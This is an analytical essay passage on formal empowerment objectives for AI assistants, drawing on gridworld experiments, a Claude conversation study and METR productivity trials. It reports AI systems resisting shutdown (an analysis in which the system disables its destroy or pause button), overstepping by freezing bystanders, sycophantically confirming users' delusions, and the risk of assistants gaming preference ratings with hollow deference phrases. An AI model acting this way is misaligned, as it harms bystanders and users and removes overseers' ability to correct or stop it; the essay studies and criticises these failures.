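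### Measuring a bystander's loss

Yang and colleagues call this kind of loss bystander disempowerment. They add up a bystander's effective empowerment over a whole episode, giving later steps slightly less weight, and write $J_B$ for the expected total. The loss that a trained assistant $\pi_A$ causes is

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, in the same surroundings with the same people. If $D_B$ is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. The measure concerns her own influence and not just which places remain within reach. If an assistant carried her from room to room as it saw fit, she could still end up in any of them, but her own actions would no longer determine which.

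The researchers also give a condition under which the bystander must lose empowerment. They define a trade-off action as one that raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$, compared with the reference. Let $\eta$ be how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions, added up over the episode, and let $\epsilon$ be the most the bystander can gain from everything else. If $\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon$, she loses on balance. For example, if the assistant takes five extra trade-off actions and each lowers her empowerment by at least 0.2 bits, she loses at least one bit, which gains of less than one bit elsewhere cannot offset.

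This records losses more than it predicts them, since nobody knows $\eta$ until they have trained the assistant and observed it. The loss assigned to each action also includes everything that follows from it, so adding up the losses from several steps can count the same later loss more than once.

### Boxes, hallways and a freeze action

Yang and colleagues built a set of simulated worlds called Disempower-Grid. A user and a bystander walk around a small grid, and each earns a point for reaching a goal square. Boxes can block their way, and only the assistant can move them. The assistant maximises the user's empowerment without knowing either person's goal. The first version of the paper, from November 2025, describes one hand-designed example for each of four levels of capability.

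| What the assistant can do | What happened to the bystander |
|---|---|
| Walk around, push and pull boxes | The assistant pushed a box into a hallway and left it there, blocking her exit |
| Walk around and push boxes, but not pull them | She lost about as much control, although the user gained less |
| Move any box without being on the grid itself | She lost control even though the assistant could not stand in her way |
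| Move any box, and freeze her for four steps | The assistant froze her more often as training went on |

In the first example, the assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without touching the box. The bystander's loss therefore did not benefit the user, but nothing in the objective discouraged it.

The later version extends the test to 400 random five-by-five layouts, with empowerment computed three steps ahead, and compares empowerment with an objective that serves the user's particular goal. When the assistant could freeze the bystander, she lost control in 27% of layouts if it maximised the user's empowerment and in 96% if it pursued the user's goal. These were the lowest and highest shares across all the conditions.

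This result partly favours empowerment, because the assistant with the most dangerous tool harmed bystanders far less often when it aimed to increase the user's options in general than when it worked towards one goal. Yang and colleagues conclude that greater capability does not steadily increase the harm, and that with the right objective a more capable assistant may help its user with less damage to others. The difference between the two objectives may arise because an assistant working towards one goal benefits whenever a frozen bystander stays off the user's route. But a bystander in the way also reduces the user's options, and the assistant in the first version learned to freeze people with empowerment as its only objective.

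Comparing with a random assistant may also make the 27% look better than it should, because an assistant that acts at random will sometimes freeze the bystander. If freezing were one of ten available actions, she would be frozen about a third of the time. A trained assistant that seldom froze her would compare well with that, even if she would have been better off with no assistant. The same comparison makes the 96% more damning, since it means the goal-directed assistant was nearly always worse for her than random interference.

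The estimates also differ from the definition. The program tries each of the bystander's possible first moves, then moves everyone at random, including the assistant, and records where she ends up. So it detects a box that the assistant has left in her way, but not how the assistant would respond to her next move. The random moves do have one advantage over using her real behaviour, which would give a bystander who sticks to a planned route a score close to zero whatever the assistant did.

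These percentages don't estimate how often bystanders would lose control in a home or an office. The program that generates the layouts starts the user boxed in and keeps the boxes off the bystander's shortest path, so the user has a lot to gain and the bystander a lot to lose. The simulated people also never adapt. A real colleague might ask someone to move the box, which would reduce her loss, or give up on the hallway, which would make the loss harder to notice.

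### Serving the bystander as well

An obvious remedy is for the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this joint objective on 110 versions of one hand-designed grid. They moved the goals and a key but kept the walls, boxes and starting positions, so every version had a narrow hallway and a user trapped in a corner. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of the 110 versions. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway.

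The researchers report that the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect in the rest. An appendix to the first version reverses the split, with a rise in 51 layouts and no rise in 55. Where the bystander gained, her empowerment was only 2.08% above its level with a random assistant, and in the other layouts it was 0.59% below that level. The joint objective therefore mostly prevented harm to the bystander, and the layouts were close variants of a grid designed to produce that harm.

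With this protection, the user earned significantly less reward than with an assistant of her own, while the bystander earned significantly more. Yang and colleagues leave open whether that trade-off is fair. It may well be, but people who buy an assistant might not choose one that divides its efforts between them and their neighbours. The designers would also need to know what every bystander can do, which is hard in a crowd.

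A plain sum also allows the assistant to take one bit from a bystander to give the user two. Heitzig and Potham's inequality-averse aggregate penalizes trades that leave someone with very little, and they suggest using it to limit an ordinary assistant, which would serve its user only through actions that are not expected to reduce people's aggregate power in the long run. This would protect the weakest people, but not every bystander. If a user has one bit and a bystander has three, an action that leaves them with two each raises the aggregate, so the assistant could do this without the bystander's consent.

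### Whether people can switch it off

The assistant can also end up with control that people used to have. Heitzig and Potham study whether their assistant would let a person pause or destroy it. She has $y$ bits of power while the assistant is running and helping her, and only $x$ while it is off. Each working button gives her one more bit, because she can choose whether to use it. The assistant decides whether the buttons work. It assigns probability $p$ to her choosing a pause at each step, and probability $q$ to her pressing the destroy button.

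She loses the system's help temporarily if it is paused and permanently if it is destroyed. Heitzig and Potham conclude that for most parameter values the system disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless $p$, $q$ or the value of its help is too large. In their simulation, with $y = 100$, $x = 90$ and a discount factor of 0.99, she keeps the pause button if $p$ is below about 1/11.

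The direction of this result is right, but the threshold does not follow from their own objective. With one person who has $I$ bits, the objective scores each moment as $-2^{-\xi\eta I}$, where $\eta$ now stands for their aversion to trading power over time. The proof uses $-I^{-\xi\eta}$ instead, which makes the loss of ten bits out of 100 look mild. If we put the objective's own formula into the proof, with $\xi = \eta = 1$ and $d = y - x$, she keeps the pause button only if

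$$\gamma_r\, p < \frac{1}{2^{d}-1}$$

| Bits she loses during a pause ($d$) | Highest $p$, published approximation | Highest $p$, objective's own formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | Any |
| 2 | 51% | 34% |
| 3 | 34% | 14% |
| 5 | 20% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |

A system that adds ten bits to a person's power would disable its pause button if it predicted that she would want to pause it in more than about one step in a thousand. This threshold falls as the system becomes more useful, and it falls much faster than the published numbers suggest.

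The model also leaves out the main reason for having such a button, which is to stop a system that isn't helping. In this example a running system always helps, so every pause is a loss, and the button is worth exactly one bit whatever she wants it for. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their system may refuse to be destroyed or even paused. They are not sure that this is undesirable, because the system refuses only when refusing increases people's power as the system measures it. But a person is most likely to press the button when she thinks the system has measured something wrongly.

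Heitzig and Potham also expect that the system might gain more power than the people it serves. For example, it might share all its scientific findings but be the only one able to understand some of them well enough to use them. The objective counts only people's power, so a discovery that gave people two bits of power would score the same whether the system gained ten bits or none. They call it debatable whether the system's advantage is a problem if people become more powerful too. That depends on whether the system will keep using its advantage for people's benefit. Heitzig and Potham take this as given because their calculation uses the system's planned policy.

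### Three bits or none

The political philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that people can be unfree even if nobody ever interferes with them. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master lets the slave do as he likes, but could stop him at any time without answering for it. Pettit calls this domination, and defines freedom as its absence. On his account, a person needs some control over those who could interfere with her, for example through laws she can enforce.

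Suppose a person must leave a room through one of eight doors, each leading somewhere different. She can open one by herself, but the assistant has to unlock the other seven. With the assistant's help, she has $\log_2 8$, or three bits of empowerment. Without it, she has $\log_2 1$, or zero. Individual power gives the same two numbers if each destination is a goal. The higher number applies if the assistant is confidently predicted to help, and the same is true for any option that a company could withdraw. If there is a 1% chance that the assistant will refuse, and she finds out before choosing a door, her average empowerment is 2.97 bits.

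Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer would accept that answer. They have replied to Pettit that another person's power reduces our freedom only to the extent that the person is likely to use it. They add that domination usually does reduce people's options, because they have to stay on good terms with whoever holds the power. A formula with a long enough horizon can reflect this loss. If the person can first choose whether to criticise the company that runs the assistant, and then choose a door, she has 16 possible courses of action, or four bits. If criticism makes the company withdraw its help, only nine remain, or 3.17 bits. The formula cannot measure dependence on a company that would never react, and Pettit thinks that this dependence matters too.

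The 2025 version of Heitzig and Potham's theory includes something close to a measure of domination but does not use it as one. They calculate two values for each of a person's goals. The first assumes that the assistant will take the worst action it has not ruled out, and they use it to predict how a cautious person would behave. The second assumes the assistant's actual behavior, and only this value counts towards her power. If they used the first value to score her power, she would have zero bits at the eight doors until the assistant made a binding promise to unlock them, and three bits afterwards.

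Such a score would give the assistant a strong reason to make binding commitments, but these would hold only as long as its owner could not change the software. The score would also leave out anything people can achieve only with voluntary help, including much of what friends do for one another.

Domination can also arise between people. A manager whose assistant controls every meeting room has power over her colleagues even if she is generous with the rooms. Heitzig and Potham leave for future work the study of how people can affect others' ability to attain their goals.

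### Planning for a breakdown

To stop people from becoming too dependent on the system, Heitzig and Potham suggest making it assume, when planning, a small chance at every step that it will stop working, start acting at random, or start trying to minimise people's power. In the last case, the calculation reverses the sign of people's power from that point on. They don't work through an example, but the eight doors can serve as one.

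Suppose the assistant can either go on unlocking all the doors or make her keys to five of them. With the keys, she can open six doors whether or not the assistant works, which gives her 2.58 bits permanently. If the assistant assumes it will work forever, it doesn't make the keys, because unlocking all the doors gives her three bits. With the same parameters as before, it makes the keys if it assumes a chance of permanent breakdown above about one in 2,000 per step. Heitzig and Potham recommend assuming a rate greater than $1-\gamma_r$, which is one in a hundred here, so the assistant would make them.

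The remedy therefore works when the assistant can offer a substitute nearly as good as its own help. The remedy could also change the result about the off switch, since a system that predicted it would one day turn hostile would have a reason to leave the destroy button working. But once hostile, the system could disable the button unless the designers had put it out of reach.

Planning for a breakdown can do harm when there is no substitute for the system. A system that assumes it will soon fail might withhold a treatment that patients could not continue without it, although most would rather have the treatment while it lasts. The designer also chooses the assumed failure rate rather than forecasting it, and the rate stays the same however much people come to rely on the system. But a company is likely to be more tempted to raise its price or change its terms as that reliance grows. Having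 keys to five doors leaves the person with less to lose, but the company still controls the other two.

### Losses too small to see

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI system seizes control. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and purchases. As AI takes over more of the work, governments and companies have less reason to respond to people. Losses of influence in one area can then speed up losses in another, for example when companies that no longer depend on workers use their wealth to influence laws.

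Each person's options might increase while this happens, because goods become cheaper and assistants more capable. Individual empowerment scores would then rise, and the loss of political control would hardly lower them. Suppose 10,001 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each of the others is equally likely to vote either way. One person's vote decides the result about 0.8% of the time, which gives her 0.000046 bits of empowerment over it. If the government stops honouring the result, her score falls by only that amount. Adding one film to the hundred she can choose from raises it by 0.014 bits, about 300 times as much. The 10,001 individual losses add up to less than half a bit, although the voters as a group have lost a full bit, which was all their control over the decision.

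Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest that their monitoring method, which compares how often people attain their goals with how often they would by chance, could provide a "quantitative handle" on gradual disempowerment. They caution that the result depends partly on how the analyst divides the records into sessions. People who can no longer influence a decision may also stop trying, and the records then no longer show them failing. If they attain nine in ten of the goals they still pursue, their success rate is high despite the influence they have lost. Individual power avoids this problem because it also covers goals that nobody is currently pursuing.

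The 0.59% fall in Yang and colleagues' experiment was too small to distinguish from no change, but a hundred such falls in a row would leave a person with about 55% of her original empowerment. A monitor that compared each new assistant with the previous one could miss every step, whereas comparing each with a fixed baseline would eventually reveal the decline, provided that the score included what people were losing.

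To account for the vote, the score would have to measure people's power jointly. Heitzig and Potham's theory rules this out with an axiom called individualism, under which aggregate power depends only on each person's own power. In a footnote, they mention an alternative that also counts what groups can achieve when they pursue shared goals. As with the ten workers, someone would have to choose which groups to count and decide how much private convenience one bit of collective control is worth.

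## Whether people's sense of agency matches what they can do

Riger's distinction between a sense of empowerment and actual power suggests that asking people about their influence could fail to reveal a loss of it, just as a score might. The user study of Empower recorded preferences but not results, so it cannot show whether people judge their own influence accurately. Other researchers have compared people's approval with signs of harm in real conversations, and people's impressions of their own speed with measured times.

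### What people approve of in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic. The paper counts a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. For example, a person might be deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could disempower her by convincing her that the forest is scrubland, pressuring her into ranking economic needs above nature, or drafting a public comment that misstates her position.

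The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so they mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. They compare it to a visit to a doctor, who controls the patient's access to medicines and shapes her understanding of her own health. This creates potential for disempowerment even if the doctor always acts in her interest.

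To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger model rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of harm. The larger model also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as regret. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but that test is lenient on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would pass it for every conversation that was not severe.

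Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. The researchers found signs of actual harm to beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

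Claude rarely invented falsehoods in these conversations. More often, it agreed too readily with what people already believed, such as that relatives or intelligence services were stalking them. In other conversations, people asked Claude to judge their partners or to write complete messages, which they seem to have sent word for word. Some immediately regretted the messages, saying things like "it wasn't me".

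To find out whether people liked such conversations, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings for these conversations with the share across the whole sample.

| Kind of distortion | Example of severe potential | Approval with moderate or severe potential | Approval where harm was visible |
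|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | The user trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Above average | Well below average |

The last column seems to show that people notice when an assistant has distorted their judgments or actions but not when it has distorted their beliefs, though this contrast comes partly from the study's method. The signs of distorted actions and judgments often included regret, and people who express regret are likely to give a thumbs-down. The main sign of a distorted belief was that someone had adopted it or acted on it, which requires no regret. If a person sent a message that misrepresented her and never realised it, the study would probably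 not have counted her among the visible cases. The finding about beliefs is still worrying because it suggests that people can approve of a conversation that has misled them.

The higher approval for conversations with potential is harder to interpret. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, so it may reflect a useful answer elsewhere in it. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a reply that left the decision to them. The pattern held across subjects, so it isn't just a result of people rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones. But some of these people may have been right to approve. Someone who struggles to write a letter of condolence may be grateful for a complete draft that says exactly what she feels.

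The share of rated interactions with moderate or severe potential also rose over the year, sharply around June 2025. The researchers do not attribute the rise to any one cause. Newer models may have contributed, and there may also have been changes in who left ratings and how willing they were to discuss their troubles.

This kind of disempowerment is very different from a fall in channel capacity. Suppose an assistant wrongly convinces a woman that her four closest friends are plotting against her. She could still phone any of them for help, so if each call would lead to a different outcome, she has two bits of empowerment. If she calls nobody, her effective empowerment over these outcomes is zero. But if she confronts one of the four at random, and each confrontation leads to a different outcome, it is two bits. Neither quantity measures whether her belief is true. The study explicitly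 concerns outcomes, not capacities, so it cannot show whether people became less able to influence their lives. A thumbs-up is not a report of feeling in control either, although people might plausibly give one because they feel they have handled a problem well.

### Developers who felt faster and were slower

Ratings also don't show what people would have achieved without the assistant. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated this for programmers in a randomised trial (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw with even odds decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude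 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the results correspond to these times with AI:

| Source | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting time savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

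The programmers' own records of how long each task took revealed the slowdown, but their overall impression was wrong. One reason may be that nobody does the same task both with and without AI. A programmer who finishes in two hours has to imagine how long the other method would have taken, whereas the trial could compare averages over many tasks.

The trial also shows how counting options can mislead. Programmers who were allowed to use AI could still ignore it, so they had all their original options and some new ones. Adding possible actions can never lower empowerment, yet these programmers took longer. Individual power could in principle reflect the slowdown, because it discounts slower success, but only if the model of the programmers' behaviour included a tendency to use tools that slow them down.

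The programmers misjudged their speed, which is only one part of felt agency. A programmer can work more slowly but feel more in control of the code, or the reverse. The researchers caution that many likely causes of the slowdown were specific to this setting, where experts worked on large projects they knew very well.

AI tools have improved greatly since then. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for ten of the original programmers and by 4% for 47 new ones. The confidence intervals run from 38% faster to 9% slower and from 15% faster to 9% slower, so a small slowdown is possible in both groups. METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks the true gains are probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had not submitted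 some tasks for the same reason. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The tasks on which AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing from the data.

Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers how much they gained from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Three different questions about how much more valuable their work had become had median answers between 1.4 and 2 times. METR had expected such a gap, because people use AI for extra tasks that were not worth doing before. For example, a researcher might build an interactive display of her data that would once have taken far longer, but that adds little to her project. She can now do more things, which would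 raise a count of her options, but she is hardly closer to her main goal.

METR's employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. METR suspects that knowing about the trial made their answers more accurate. It also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

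Estimates based on records of work suggest real gains by 2026, but they are rough too. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) found that seven of its technical staff completed tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with Claude Code, a coding assistant. METR treats these numbers as a soft upper limit on the benefit. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding assistants had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming each line of code was worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with him. AI probably speeds up many programmers now, so the slowdown of early 2025 is a poor guide to current tools. The trial's finding about perception may still hold, since newer tools do not make it any easier to imagine how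 long a task would have taken without them.

### What people can do once the assistant is gone

How fast people work with an assistant is also different from what they can do alone. In METR's follow-up, one programmer completed none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. In the survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, though METR considers this weak evidence. People might answer this way because they have lost skills, or because the tools are so useful that working without them seems pointless. METR's trials cannot separate these explanations, because they compare the same people's tasks with and without AI over the same months. To test for lost skill, researchers could give the assistant to a random half of the participants for a while, take it away, and then compare how both halves perform without it.

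Whether losing a skill is disempowering depends partly on the definition. *Who's in Charge?* does not count someone as disempowered if she starts using satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars. It counts lost skills only if people need them to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. This seems right as long as the satellites work, but if they might fail, she depends on them much as the person at the eight doors depends on her assistant.

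### How a feeling of control can mislead

Psychologists call felt agency the "sense of agency". In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) draw on psychology and neuroscience to argue that others can manipulate this sense and that having it does not guarantee real influence. They think people have not evolved reliable protection against losing agency. An AI system could therefore play a growing part in causing people's actions while those people still believe they are the cause.

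They also argue that an assistant could bring this about by trying to do what people want. If it can influence what they want, it can succeed by steering them towards wishes that are easy to satisfy. In their simulations, simple learning programs recommended actions to simulated people without lying or coercion. Small random biases in the recommendations could grow until some choices had almost disappeared. When the programs could also affect people's values, those values sometimes changed drastically, even though the programs' influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

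The simulations show that such a process is possible, but not how quickly it would affect real people, who have friends, habits and other sources of advice. The psychological evidence shows that people's feeling of control is sometimes mistaken, but the feeling may still be a useful sign of influence in ordinary life. For example, someone who turns a steering wheel and feels the car turn is nearly always right to think they caused it.

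### Whether people seek what the formula measures

Researchers can also compare people with the formula by watching what they pursue when nobody gives them a goal. If people reliably move towards states with more options, empowerment might describe something they want, even when they report it inaccurately.

Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, studied 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and discover up to 720 other elements by combining two at a time, such as fire and earth to make lava. The researchers defined an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can help make. "Human" leads to 83, while "alien" leads only to "UFO". This count is not a channel capacity, but the two are closely related in a world without randomness.

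Players tended to use a new element immediately if it could lead to many others. They were also more likely to continue playing after recently finding such elements. When the researchers compared the combinations players chose with random alternatives, empowerment predicted choices better than a preference for rarely used elements (regression coefficients of 0.38 and 0.22). A preference for recently used elements was a stronger predictor than either (1.76), but empowerment still predicted choices after the researchers controlled for this.

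Players may seem to prefer empowerment partly because they prefer combinations that work, since a failed combination leads to nothing. Brändle and colleagues therefore compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failed choices with failed ones, and found a coefficient for empowerment of 0.08. This analysis used the game's true rules, while the main one used predictions of what players would expect, so their coefficients are not strictly comparable. Still, the small coefficient suggests that much of the apparent preference for empowerment was a preference for combinations that work.

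The most revealing comparison was between two smaller versions of the game, each with about a hundred paid players. Both had the same rules for which elements combine, but one used ordinary names and pictures, while the other used scrambled pictures and meaningless names such as "Vode" and "Nank".

| Version | Average number of elements found | Coefficient for empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 89 | 0.30 |
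| Meaningless names | 28 | −0.05 |

Each element opened up the same number of possibilities in both versions of the game, but players sought the more empowering elements only when they could guess which ones they were. People therefore seem to pursue the options they believe an action will open. Their beliefs were accurate in this game because fire and water behave much as they do in life. In a less familiar setting, such as a choice between pension schemes, the same motive could lead people to pursue options that do not exist.

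The game also makes it hard to tell whether players value options for their own sake. The goal of Little Alchemy is to discover elements, so an element that leads to 83 others helps players succeed. Players also keep every element they make, so they never have to give up one option to get another. People give up options when they have a child or board a tourist submarine, and the game provides no evidence about how they make such choices.

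Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, used a measure much closer to the original one. They had 24 adults and 26 children play Crafter for up to 20 minutes without a stated aim. Players in this game gather materials, make tools and fight for survival. For each situation a player had encountered, the researchers calculated the channel capacity from the player's next action to the state that followed, then added up these capacities.

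People with higher total empowerment made significantly more progress through the game's achievements (p < 0.05). The variety of situations they had visited was also associated with progress, but a measure of how much new information they gained was not. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that novelty may be a better guide for beginners, and control later on.

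The correlation does not show that people were trying to gain control. The researchers estimated the effects of actions from each player's experience and assumed that any action the player had not tried was equally likely to lead to every outcome. A player therefore raised her total by discovering what actions do. The game's achievements mark nearly all the meaningful changes a player can cause, so players who unlock more of them tend to have higher totals, whatever their motives. Lidayan and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that their results depend on how they describe the game's states.

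One smaller finding supports goals over options as an explanation. Among the ten children who talked to themselves enough to be analysed, those who more often mentioned a goal, such as finding meat or collecting stones, achieved much more (ρ = 0.8, p = 0.005). This is only weak evidence, because the sample was small and the analysis didn't correct for multiple comparisons, but it fits the theory that people gain control because they are trying to get something.

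People's feelings may still correspond to formal empowerment in some activities. Lidayan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Melnikoff and colleagues that linked higher empowerment to flow, the enjoyable state of being absorbed in an activity. If that link holds, an activity could also produce flow by giving people control over things that do not matter to them outside it, as many games do.

### Training on approval, or on a model of the world

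Developers often train AI assistants on people's approval. People choose between answers, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write answers that the model scores highly. People usually judge an answer soon after reading it, when they know whether it makes them feel confident but not how it will affect their lives.

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant whether she handled an argument with her partner well. The assistant could say that she did and call her partner manipulative, or it could ask what she had hoped would come of the conversation. Reassurance may leave her feeling more in control, but the question may do more to help her repair the relationship. If most people in her position prefer the reassurance, training on those preferences will make answers like it more common.

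*Who's in Charge?* tested whether a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also favours disempowering ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering answers. The preference model then picked the best answer from larger and larger batches. If it favoured disempowering answers, their share of the picks would have risen with the size of the batch, but the share barely changed in either direction. This is better than the thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but it also means the preference model did little to discourage such answers.

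The researchers suggest training preference models to take empowerment into account. In their own test, however, the AI model that judged the answers sometimes rated identical advice differently depending on whether the assistant had added a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained on those ratings could learn to add the phrase without changing its advice or giving people any more autonomy.

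An objective computed from a model of the world avoids part of this problem. A formula for empowerment or individual power has no term for a person's approval, so flattery cannot raise the score just by pleasing her. Flattery can still raise the score by changing what she does, and the formula may not penalize a false belief, as in the example of the woman who suspects her friends.

The calculation also depends on the accuracy of the model, and if designers build the model from people's reports, it can contain the same mistaken impressions. For example, a programmer might have 110 minutes to finish a task that takes her 100 minutes without AI. A model based on the estimates in METR's trial would predict 80 minutes with AI, so an assistant guided by individual power would encourage her to use AI to finish sooner. If AI slowed her down as much as it slowed the programmers in the trial, she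 would need 119 minutes and miss the deadline.

Mitelut and colleagues conclude that AI systems must increasingly evaluate people's future agency, because people cannot do it reliably themselves. But someone would have to check those evaluations, and people can do this better than their mistaken impressions suggest. The programmers in METR's trial misjudged the overall effect of AI, but the times they recorded after each task were accurate enough to reveal the mistake. People could use similar records to find an AI system's mistakes, provided that they still do some of the work without its help.
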